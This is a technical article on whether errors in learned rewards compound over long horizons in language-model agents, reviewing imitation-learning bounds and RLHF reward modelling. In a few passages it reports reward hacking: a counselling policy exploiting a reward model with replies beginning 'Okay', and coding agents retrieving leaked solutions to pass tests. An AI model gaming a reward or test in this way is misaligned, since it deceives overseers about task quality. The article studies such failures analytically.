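# Does learned reward error compound with horizon in agentic language models?

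## What would it mean for reward error to compound?

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task by repeatedly issuing a command and reading the response. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score (the reward) and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. When no program can check the work, the score often comes from a second model trained on human or AI judgements of which answers are better, and is called a learned reward.

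Learned rewards contain mistakes, and many of these rewards are based on judgements of single replies, while an agent may act a hundred times before it finishes. If each mistake does a little harm and the losses only add up, the total loss over a hundred actions is about ten times the loss over ten. If mistakes also make later mistakes more likely or more harmful, the total loss grows faster than the number of actions, and the errors compound. Imitation-learning theory, which studies machines that copy an expert, has precise results on this for errors in the copied behaviour, but those results don't necessarily apply to errors in the reward.

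### A software agent at work

Suppose an agent receives a bug report that a sign-up form rejects people born on 29 February. On turn 1 the agent searches the code for date checks and gets three file names. On turn 2 it opens one file, which holds a table of month lengths with 28 days for February. On turn 3 it changes the 28 to 29. On turn 4 it runs the tests, and one fails because the form now accepts 29 February 2023, a date that never existed. On turn 5 it adds a leap-year rule, on turn 6 the tests pass, and on turn 7 it submits the patch.

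Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, give a notation for agents of this kind. At turn $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, which may include written reasoning as well as a tool call, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$. The state is the whole history up to that point,

$$s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the original prompt. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the model seen as a rule that gives a probability to each action in each state. The full sequence of turns is the trajectory $\tau$, and the number of turns is the horizon $H$, which is 7 in the example. Real runs differ in length, so *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains software agents too, pads short ones with empty turns up to a fixed horizon.

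The agent writes part of its own state. By turn 4 the history contains the wrong edit from turn 3, and everything the agent does next depends on it. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn interaction, draw the line here between static tests, where the transcript stays the same whatever the model answers, and interactive tasks, where each answer changes what comes next. They write the goal of an interactive task as an expected sum over turns. With $r(s_t, a_t)$ for the reward at turn $t$, the total expected reward is

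$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The subscript $\tau \sim \pi$ means that the average is over trajectories the policy produces, so changing the policy changes the states as well as the actions. A single score at the end of the task fits the same formula, with every reward except the last equal to zero.

Reward error is defined by comparing $\hat r$, the learned score that training uses, with $r^*$, a reward that would capture what the developers intended. For most tasks nobody can write $r^*$ down, but it lets us state the question exactly. The loss is the best policy's total reward under $r^*$ minus the total under $r^*$ of a policy trained on $\hat r$. We want to know how this loss grows with the horizon $H$.

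### From comparisons to a score

People find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual way of turning such choices into numbers, the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

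$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Developers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the whole network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula.

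The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the comparisons don't determine the scores' absolute level. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so adding any amount that depends only on the prompt would fit the data equally well. This is harmless when the model writes one reply. But an agent's "prompt" at turn $t$ is the state $s_t$, which its earlier actions helped create, and a sum of scores over turns includes all of these arbitrary amounts. In principle, two reward models that agree on every single-turn comparison can therefore rank two whole trajectories in opposite orders.

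Reinforcement learning then raises the expected score, usually with a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift towards weaknesses in the reward model and away from real improvement. The objective contains one prompt and one reply, with no next state, so Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, class preference tuning as a decision problem with a horizon of one.

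### Conversations cut into single replies

Developers have to convert multi-turn conversations to fit this objective. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the common conversion, which treats everything before the last reply in an $H$-turn conversation as one long prompt and trains the model only on the last reply. For the bug-fixing agent, this would mean taking four turns from a stored log and training on comparisons between possible fifth turns.

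Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, observe that the preference datasets widely used to train reward models also contain mostly single-turn pairs, or conversations that differ only in the final turn. This is because comparing two long conversations takes a rater much more time than comparing two replies. One exception is *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), which builds a benchmark from pairs of complete tool-use trajectories, ranked on criteria such as planning and recovery from mistakes.

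A single-turn reward model takes the history as input, without the turns that follow. The histories used to train both the reward model and the policy came from some other model or person, but a deployed agent continues from turns it wrote itself. Gao and colleagues identify this as covariate shift, a difference between the states in the training data and the states the agent reaches when it acts.

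### Outcome rewards in current agents

Many current agents do not learn from single-turn scores. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a general move from preference models to verifiable rewards, such as unit tests for code or answer checks in mathematics. It attributes the move to the fact that training on verifiable rewards can run much longer before the policy learns to game them. The open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, gives its general tool-using agent a reward of 1 if the server ends in the required state and 0 otherwise.

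How such a score reaches the individual turns is clearest in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models. The policy attempts the same task $G$ times, a verifier gives each trajectory one final score $r_i$, and the training signal for trajectory $i$ is its standing within the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every word the agent wrote in trajectory $i$ receives the same $A_i$ (apart from a correction for which version of the policy wrote it). In the leap-year example, the wrong edit on turn 3 and its repair on turn 5 would get equal credit. No turn has its own score, so there are no turn-level scoring errors to accumulate.

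These systems still use learned judgement, but mostly to score finished trajectories rather than individual turns. *K2-Horizon* combines programmatic checks with a language-model grader for tool-use training, and uses a language-model judge to inspect the finished files in office-work training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses rules and test cases where tasks are easy to verify. Elsewhere it replaces the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number, with a language model that reasons through a rubric before scoring a trajectory. A judge that scores only the finished trajectory can err only once per trajectory, not once per turn, although a long trajectory may well be harder to judge. The worry about accumulating turn-level error therefore applies only to the part of present training where a learned model scores replies or turns one at a time. Open-ended conversation is the main case,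 and Baldo and colleagues still use preference models for clinical counselling and creative writing.

### Policy error, reward error and omitted consequences

When an agent does badly on a long task, the fault can lie in three places, and the final result alone does not show which.

A *policy error* is a failure to do what training rewarded. For example, an agent that was always rewarded for running the tests before submitting might, in an unfamiliar state, submit without running them, even though the reward was correct. The classical theory of imitation learning is about these errors.

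A *reward error* is a wrong score. Suppose that on turn 3 the agent makes a tidy edit with a confident explanation, and the reward model gives it a high score although the code is wrong. A policy that learns perfectly from that score will make such edits more often. A counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues shows this effect. Their reward model picked the preferred reply in about 78% of test comparisons. During training, its score for the policy kept rising, while quality on a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%.

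Verifiable rewards contain errors too. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) points out that tests for coding agents check only the final state of the code. A wrong patch can pass (a false positive) and a correct one can fail (a false negative). In about 4% of the trajectories in the team's training data, the agent retrieved material that contained the solution. Those trajectories passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all trajectories, so the reward favoured retrieving the solution.

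*Omitted consequences* are harder to see, because the score can be right for the turn being rated. On turn 1, the agent could write a small script to reproduce the bug, or it could edit the date check at once. A rater who sees only that turn may reasonably find the edit more helpful, since the script fixes nothing yet. But the script would have exposed the leap-year problem before the agent made the wrong edit. One reason *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) gives for not collecting preferences turn by turn is that the quality of an action can change dramatically with the actions that follow it.

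Omitting later consequences is different from reward error. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy $\pi$ to the end. A good long-run choice has a high $Q^\pi(s,a)$, but single-turn training selects for a high $\hat r(s,a)$. These can differ even if the learned reward is perfect, with $\hat r = r^*$ everywhere. More accurate labels for single replies would therefore reduce reward error without making training account for later consequences. The distinction depends on what the raters were asked, though. If the instruction was "choose the turn that most helps the whole task", a label that ignores later turns is wrong, and the omission is a reward error.

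### Adding up, squaring and all-or-nothing success

Let $\varepsilon$ be the average loss per turn from errors made on that turn. If no error affects any other turn, the total loss over $H$ turns is $\varepsilon H$. If one error can also spoil all the turns after it, the total can grow like $\varepsilon H^2$, which Li, Qiang and colleagues cite as the worst case for imitation. Going from 10 turns to 100 multiplies the first total by 10 and the second by 100. If a turn can lose at most 1 unit, the total cannot exceed $H$, so the squared growth cannot continue past $H = 1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon H^2$ equals $H$.

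A third calculation is common in discussions of agents. If a task succeeds only when every step is right, and each step is right with probability $p$, the task succeeds with probability $p^H$. The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $p = 0.99$.

| Turns | Proportional loss, $\varepsilon H$ | Squared loss, $\varepsilon H^2$ | Success, $p^H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 25 | 61% |
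| 100 | 1 | 100 (ceiling) | 37% |

The fall to 37% comes from slips adding up, not from compounding in the strict sense. The expected number of slips in 100 steps is exactly 1, the sum of the per-step probabilities. The probability of failure, $1 - p^H$, is 63%, and it can never exceed $H(1-p)$, so it grows more slowly than in proportion to the horizon. The success rate is so low because the scoring rule counts the whole task as failed after one slip.

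The formula also assumes that the agent never repairs a slip, but in the short example the agent repaired its turn 3 slip in turn 5. An agent that slips on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten slips has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so it succeeds on 90% of 100-step tasks.

It also matters whether slips are independent. Suppose the agent never slips on half of all tasks, which are easy, and slips on 2% of steps in the other half. The average is still 1%, yet the agent completes about 57% of 100-step tasks, because the slips are concentrated in the hard ones. Independence is especially doubtful for reward errors. A policy error may happen by chance, but the policy learns from a reward error and repeats the learned behaviour wherever the same situation returns, as the counselling model did with "Okay".

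## When do imitation errors grow faster than the horizon?

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert, such as a skilled engineer or a stronger model, from records of what the expert did. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the policy learns to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Training uses no reward, so every failure is a policy error.

### The squared bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a cloned policy's regret, the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's, can grow with the square of the horizon. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains that covariate shift causes this growth.

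The derivation is short. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and each turn pays a reward between 0 and 1. Let $e_t$ be the probability that the cloned policy would disagree with the expert at turn $t$, in the states the expert reaches, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $e_t$ over the $H$ turns. Now let the cloned policy act. Until its first mistake it is in states the expert could have reached, so the chance that the first mistake comes at turn $t$ is at most $e_t$. After that, the training data may contain nothing like the current state, and the policy can lose the whole reward on each of the $H-t+1$ turns that remain, counting turn $t$ itself. With $\pi^E$ for the expert and $\pi$ for the learner,

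$$J(\pi^E) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} e_t\,(H-t+1) \;\le\; H\sum_{t=1}^{H} e_t \;=\; H^2\varepsilon .$$

One factor of $H$ counts the chances to slip, and the other counts the turns that a slip can spoil.

If an agent errs on each turn with probability $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and never repairs a mistake, every turn from the first mistake onwards is lost. Turn $t$ is therefore lost with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, and summing over 100 turns gives an expected loss of about 4.9 turns. If each mistake affected only the turn on which it happened, the expected loss would be 0.1 turns.

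| Horizon | Each mistake costs one turn | No mistake is ever repaired | The bound, $H^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Going from 10 turns to 100 multiplies the unrepaired loss by about 89, close to the 100 expected from quadratic growth. Going from 100 turns to 1,000 multiplies it by only 75, because most trajectories contain a mistake by then and the loss per turn has less room to grow.

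Nobody can improve the bound without adding assumptions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the previous correct item, but then has to predict from its own output. Its expected number of mistakes is the same as for a binary sequence in which one error flips every later item until another error flips them back. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 items, that is about 4.7 mistakes. Mistakes can therefore grow almost quadratically with the horizon even when some errors happen to cancel earlier ones.

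### Correction on the learner's own states

If the trouble is that the expert never visited the learner's states, an obvious remedy is to ask the expert about them. Ross and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developers train a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. That policy performs the task itself, and the developers record the states it reaches, including the bad ones.
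3. The expert gives the action it would have taken in each of these states. These answers serve only as labels, and nobody executes them.
4. The developers add the new pairs to all the old ones and train the next policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and at the end the developers keep the policy that does best on validation runs.

In early rounds, the expert can also choose the action on some fraction of turns, so that weak first policies don't fill the dataset with states a better policy would never reach.

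For the bug-fixing agent, an expert labeller would see the history in which the agent had already changed 28 to 29 and one test had failed, and might answer with the leap-year rule. Demonstrations by an engineer who never makes that edit would contain no such state. (Li, Qiang and colleagues have since adapted the procedure to language-model agents.)

The original experiments used two video games. In one, the racing game Super Tux Kart, a simple steering controller learned from a human driver on a track with no barriers. More laps of human driving did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which gradually replaces the expert's control with the learner's, the kart still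 fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and it always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned policy sometimes ended up right against an obstacle and stayed there, because no demonstration included that position. The interactive methods eventually learned to get free because their own runs added that position to the data.

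### What one mistake costs

Why correction can bring squared growth down to a straight line is easiest to see from an identity known as the performance-difference lemma. Let $Q^E(s,a)$ be the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then letting the expert finish the task. The lemma states that

$$J(\pi^E) - J(\pi) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \pi,\; a_t \sim \pi}\Big[\,Q^E\big(s_t, \pi^E(s_t)\big) - Q^E(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

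To prove it, let $J_t$ be the expected total reward when the learner acts for the first $t$ turns and the expert acts for the rest. Then $J_0$ is the expert's expected total, $J_H$ is the learner's, and the regret is the sum of the differences $J_{t-1}-J_t$ from $t=1$ to $H$. In both $J_{t-1}$ and $J_t$, the learner acts before turn $t$ and the expert acts after it, so they differ only in who acts at turn $t$. The bracket in the formula is the resulting difference in value, starting from a state the learner reached.

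Each bracket is zero when the learner agrees with the expert. When they disagree, call the largest possible value $\mu$. This is the recoverability of the task, the most that one wrong action can cost if an expert acts from then on. (A small $\mu$ means an easy recovery, so the name runs backwards.) If the learner disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\tilde\varepsilon$ of turns in its own states, then

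$$J(\pi^E) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \mu H \tilde\varepsilon .$$

With 100 turns and a disagreement rate of 0.1%, the bound is half a turn if an expert needs five turns to undo the worst mistake. But if one action can ruin everything that follows, $\mu$ is as large as $H$, and the bound becomes $H^2\tilde\varepsilon$, so correction gives no better guarantee than behaviour cloning. An agent's wrong edit to a file under version control has a small $\mu$, since an expert can revert it in one turn. Deleting the only copy of a customer's data could have a $\mu$ close to the value of the whole task, which later labelling cannot reduce.

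The rate $\tilde\varepsilon$ also differs from the $\varepsilon$ of the squared bound because it measures errors on the learner's states. DAgger's guarantee comes from online learning, the study of predictors that face a new loss in every round. For suitably curved losses, retraining on all the data so far is a "no-regret" method, meaning that its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. Here the loss in each round is the error rate on states the current policy itself reached, so a low average means that at least one of the policies makes few errors on its own states. The guarantee from Ross and colleagues requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $\mu H$.

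The guarantee holds only if some policy in the class can fit the expert's answers on all the states collected, including those the early policies reached through their own mistakes. If the expert's behaviour is harder to predict in those states than on a clean run, $\tilde\varepsilon$ may be well above $\varepsilon$, and the loss can still be large at the horizons that matter even though it grows only linearly.

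DAgger also counts all disagreements alike. Opening the wrong file and submitting the wrong patch are each one error, although the first wastes a turn and the second fails the task. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) introduces AggreVaTe, a version of DAgger that accounts for how much each action affects the outcome. The learner acts up to a random turn, the algorithm tries some action there, and the expert finishes the task, so the final outcome gives an estimate of $Q^E(s,a)$. The policy then learns to choose actions with high values. This trains directly on the bracketed terms in the lemma, whereas DAgger only limits how many of them are nonzero. The expert has to do much more work, completing the task from each sampled state instead of naming one action. In exchange, the label includes the later consequences that a single-turn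 reward leaves out, assuming an expert takes every later action.

### Counting whole trajectories

In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed that behaviour cloning can suit long tasks better than the results above suggest. They analysed how regret depends on the number of demonstrations, without assuming an error rate in advance, when the policy is trained with the logarithmic loss that language models use. Under this loss, the penalty is $-\ln p$ when the policy gives the expert's action probability $p$. For deterministic experts and a policy with shared parameters, they showed that regret need grow no faster than linearly in $H$, and need not grow with $H$ at all when the total reward of a trajectory has a fixed maximum.

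The argument rests on a property of logarithms. The penalties for the individual turns add up to minus the logarithm of a product, and that product is the probability the policy gives to the expert's entire sequence of actions. Training turn by turn with log loss is therefore the same as choosing the policy that makes whole demonstrations most probable. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the resulting guarantee in terms of the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions over trajectories,

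$$D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_\tau \Big(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\Big)^2,$$

which is 0 when the distributions agree and 2 when they never overlap.

Consider one wrong policy $\pi$ at distance $D_H^2$ from the expert. For a trajectory drawn from the expert, the average of $\sqrt{P^\pi(\tau)/P^E(\tau)}$ is $1 - D_H^2/2$. Over $n$ independent demonstrations these averages multiply, to at most $e^{-nD_H^2/2}$. The wrong policy can fit the data at least as well as the expert's own policy only if the product of the ratios is 1 or more, and the chance of that is also at most $e^{-nD_H^2/2}$. If the class $\Pi$ holds $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, adding up these chances shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the best-fitting policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

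$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{E}\big) \;\le\; \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

This formula does not contain $H$. Each demonstration counts as one sample, however long it is, and a policy that would go wrong at any turn, whether turn 3 or turn 90, gives a lower probability to the whole trajectory.

The last step turns distance into reward. When the expert is deterministic, let $G$ be the probability that the learner takes every one of the expert's actions along a given expert trajectory. The chance that the learner ever leaves the expert's path is the average of $1-G$, while $D_H^2$ is the average of $2(1-\sqrt G)$, and $1-G$ is never more than $2(1-\sqrt G)$. So the chance of ever leaving is at most $D_H^2$. Leaving costs at most $R$, the largest total reward a trajectory can earn, which gives

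$$J(\pi^E) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; R\cdot\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 1\%$, the learner deviates from the expert on at most about 0.37% of trajectories. If the task is pass or fail, so that $R=1$, its success rate is within 0.37 percentage points of the expert's whether the task takes 10 turns or 1,000. If each turn can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R=H$ and the learner loses at most 0.37 units of reward over 100 turns and 3.7 over 1,000.

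This is consistent with the squared bound because the two results make different assumptions. When mistakes are rare and scattered, the chance of ever leaving the expert's path is about $H\varepsilon$. Ross and Bagnell hold $\varepsilon$ fixed as tasks get longer, whereas Foster, Block and Misra hold the number of demonstrations fixed, which forces $\varepsilon$ down roughly in proportion to $1/H$. If an agent's measured error rate stays at 0.1% per turn while its tasks grow from 10 turns to 100, the newer theorem does not rule out squared growth.

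The result also depends on how one counts the data. A 100-turn demonstration contains ten times as many expert actions as a 10-turn one, yet both count as one trajectory. If developers can collect only a fixed number $B$ of expert turns, then $n = B/H$ and the bound gains another factor of $H$, which makes it quadratic again when there is a reward on every turn. The result also depends on sharing parameters across turns. If the class has a separate policy for each turn, $\ln|\Pi|$ itself grows with $H$, which would put the extra factor back. Language models avoid this problem because the same network acts at every turn.

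Foster, Block and Misra also ran experiments, including on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The regret of the cloned policies did not grow with the horizon, and in the Atari game it fell slightly. In these settings, the learner could plausibly represent the expert. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that the apparent theoretical advantage of interactive methods such as DAgger disappears when the learner can accurately represent the expert's policy, which makes the role of interaction less clear than it once seemed.

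### Stochastic and noisy experts

A language model that samples its answers is a stochastic expert, and a distillation run that trains a small model on a large one's transcripts is imitation of such an expert. The Hellinger bound still holds in this case, but the step from distance to reward is weaker. The regret is now at most $R\,D_H$ instead of $R\,D_H^2$, so the guarantee becomes

$$J(\pi^E) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; R\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

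In the earlier example, taking the square root turns 0.37% into 6.1%. The square root reflects a real difficulty, because the learner has to estimate a stochastic expert's action probabilities from repeated samples, whereas one observation is enough to learn what a deterministic expert does in a given state.

Suppose the expert tosses a fair coin at the start. Heads leads to a reward of 1 on every turn, and tails leads to no reward. A learner's estimate of the probability of heads from $n$ demonstrations is typically off by about $1/(2\sqrt n)$, and if the estimate is too low, the learner loses about $H/(2\sqrt n)$ in expected reward. Keeping that loss below one turn's reward takes about 2,500 demonstrations for a horizon of 100 and 250,000 for a horizon of 1,000. The number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy therefore grows quadratically with $H$, even though the regret for a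 fixed number of demonstrations grows only in proportion to $H$. With a single pass-or-fail reward, the loss doesn't depend on the horizon here either.

The problem is worse when the demonstrator is supposed to follow a good policy but sometimes slips, and the learner should match the policy without the slips. If the demonstrator slips on 5% of turns, only about 0.6% of 100-turn demonstrations are free of slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) shows that online interaction can be exponentially better than offline demonstrations in this setting. Its algorithm, NAIL, keeps a weight on each candidate policy, queries the demonstrator along trajectories the learner generates, and shifts weight towards the policies that best fit the answers. NAIL requires the rate and distribution of the slips, which few developers would know. Even with that information, some problems need a number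 of queries at least proportional to $H$.

### When the model cannot represent the expert

Every good result for behaviour cloning so far assumes that the policy class contains the expert. This assumption often fails, a situation theorists call misspecification. A small model may be unable to reproduce a large one, and a human engineer may act on knowledge that never appears in the agent's context. The Mario expert also had such knowledge, because it could read the game's internal state.

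Rohatgi and colleagues show that misspecification brings the horizon back even with unlimited data. They compare the policy that training selects with the best policy in the class, and ask for the smallest factor $C$ such that

$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi},P^E\big) \;\le\; C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi} D_H^2\big(P^{\pi},P^E\big) + (\text{an error that vanishes as } n \text{ grows}).$$

For next-token prediction with log loss, they construct problems in which $C$ must grow at least in proportion to $H$.

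Suppose, for example, that the class contains only two policies. Policy A copies the expert perfectly, except on one task in 10,000 where the expert works in an unusual style and A gives each of the expert's actions a probability of only one third. Policy B copies the unusual style perfectly, but on every task it has a 1% chance of a wrong first action. A is the better copy. However, its log loss on the rare task is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ per turn, which averages out to $0.00011H$ per trajectory across all tasks, while B's is about 0.01 at any horizon. With 10 turns, minimizing log loss selects A. With 100 turns, A's average loss is 0.011, so minimizing log loss selects B, and more demonstrations make that choice more certain. The chance of going wrong then rises from 0.01% to 1%.

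In terms of information alone, a better training method could help a lot. The $\rho$-estimator keeps $C$ constant by comparing the probabilities that candidates give to whole trajectories, with a cap on how much any one trajectory can count. But it has to solve a minimax problem over pairs of policies, which is impractical for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that $C$ must grow at least in proportion to $H$ for any method that minimizes a sum of separate losses for each token, a limit they call the next-token prediction barrier. For a simplified class of language models, no efficient algorithm can get far below this barrier, assuming that a standard problem from cryptography is hard. More computation can still reduce $C$ somewhat. For sequences built from two symbols, learning in blocks of $K$ symbols brings $C$ down to $H/K$, but the computation required rises steeply with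 $K$.

I would not read the barrier as a forecast for language-model agents.

Rohatgi and colleagues construct a problem for it with a misspecification of only $2^{-H}$, so the error is tiny at long horizons even after multiplying by $H$, which they note as a caveat. The result for log loss, by contrast, holds for misspecification of any size. Its effect on reward is milder than the factor $C$ suggests, because regret depends on the distance and not on its square. When $C$ grows like $H$, the bound on regret grows like $\sqrt H$ for a pass-or-fail task and like $H^{1.5}$ when every turn gives a reward, which is still compounding, though slower than the squared bound.

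Misspecification itself can also grow with the horizon. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) measures it as the probability that a policy deviates from the expert at least once in a trajectory. If a model's limits cause it to deviate on 0.1% of turns, independently, this probability is 1% for 10 turns and 9.5% for 100.

The fastest known growth is in robotics, where *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the horizon when actions are continuous quantities such as forces, even if the physical system is stable. This result doesn't directly apply to language models, because a model that chooses among finitely many tokens can match an expert's action exactly, while a controller that outputs real numbers almost never does.

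Rohatgi and colleagues show that their barrier applies to some interactive algorithms, but leave open whether the rest can get around it. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that interaction is necessary in this setting for a different reason. A learner that cannot copy the expert everywhere has to make some mistakes, and it must act to find out which ones are serious. Practising from the expert's states may not be enough. In the paper's example, a robot that can complete a backflip from the halfway point may be unable to get there.

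Their method alternates between finding the reward function under which the expert most outperforms the learner and improving the learner on that reward, starting from states in the demonstrations. They prove that this avoids quadratic compounding under a condition on how well local improvements at the expert's states can do compared with the best possible policy. The condition doesn't require the policy class to contain the expert, but it is hard to check for a large network. They also find that practice from a wider set of states helps if the set covers the states the best achievable policy would visit.

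On-policy training can create its own horizon problem. In *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, Di, Li and colleagues (2026) study a student that generates its own answers and learns from the probabilities several teachers assign to them. The usual objective drives the student towards a normalized geometric mean of the teachers' distributions over complete answers. They show that over long horizons this target can favour a wrong opening even when it ranks the complete answers correctly.

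For example, suppose two teachers both give the right opening a probability of 90% and the wrong one 10%. They continue identically after the wrong opening but word things differently after the right one, where their distributions overlap by 95% on each turn. The geometric mean multiplies the right opening's weight by 0.95 on each later turn, so after 50 turns its weight is about 0.07, below the wrong opening's 0.1. Di and colleagues note that the student's own starting model can act as a second teacher, as it does when training penalizes moving away from a reference model.

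Viano and colleagues give the most positive result for interaction under misspecification. An expert's policy may include many arbitrary choices, such as how to name a variable, that a small model cannot predict and doesn't need to predict. Their algorithm, OVI, requires only that the learner can represent $Q^E$, the value of each action when the expert finishes the task. OVI starts from the performance-difference lemma. Since the true $Q^E$ is unknown, it uses the candidate value function that makes the learner look worst compared with the expert's answers, and improves the policy against that candidate. It works through the task one turn at a time so that the states at each turn stay fixed while it learns.

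In control tasks where the expert was a network 64 units wide, OVI earned more reward than behaviour cloning, DAgger and an offline value-based method, and the gap was largest when the learner's network was much narrower than the expert's. The theoretical guarantee requires a number of expert queries that grows with the fifth power of $H$, even when total reward has a fixed maximum. Viano and colleagues also prove that no offline method can match this guarantee under the same assumption. They show that being able to represent only the reward of each turn, and not the value of what follows, is in general not enough for tasks longer than one turn, even if the learner can query an expert.

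## Does an error in a learned reward follow the same rule?

Errors in a copied policy can grow with the square of the horizon because one wrong action puts the agent in states where it does worse. A wrong score doesn't do this on its own. If a reward model overrates turn 12 of a finished trajectory, turn 13 is unchanged. The score affects later behaviour only by changing the policy during training, so how fast the loss grows depends on how far training moves the policy from the states where the scores were accurate.

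Unless a sentence names a source, the bounds and worked numbers below are short calculations from the definitions, not published results.

### Error on the policy's own states

For a policy $\pi$, let

$$\varepsilon_\pi = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s_t,a_t\sim\pi}\big|\hat r(s_t,a_t)-r^*(s_t,a_t)\big|$$

be the average size of the scoring error per turn, in the states that $\pi$ itself reaches. Write $J^*(\pi)$ for the policy's total true reward and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its total learned reward. Each turn adds at most its own average error to the gap between the two totals, so

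$$\big|\hat J(\pi)-J^*(\pi)\big| \le H\varepsilon_\pi .$$

If each turn's reward ranges from 0 to 1 and the learned reward is off by 0.02 per turn on average, the learned total is off by at most 1 out of a possible 50 over 50 turns, and by at most 10 out of 500 over 500 turns.

To get from one policy's misjudged total to a loss, compare the policy that training produces, $\hat\pi$, with the best policy under the true reward, $\pi^*$. The regret splits into three parts:

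$$J^*(\pi^*)-J^*(\hat\pi) = \big[J^*(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J^*(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The first and last brackets are scoring errors, and each is at most $H$ times the average error on the states its policy visits. The middle bracket is zero or negative if $\hat\pi$ earns the highest possible learned total. In that case the regret is at most $H(\varepsilon_{\pi^*}+\varepsilon_{\hat\pi})$, which is 2 out of 50 when $H = 50$ and both errors are 0.02.

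The classical bound for imitation is much weaker. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives it as proportional to $RH\varepsilon$, where $R$ is the largest possible total reward. If each of 50 turns can earn a reward of 1, an error rate of 2% gives a bound of 50, which is the entire reward.

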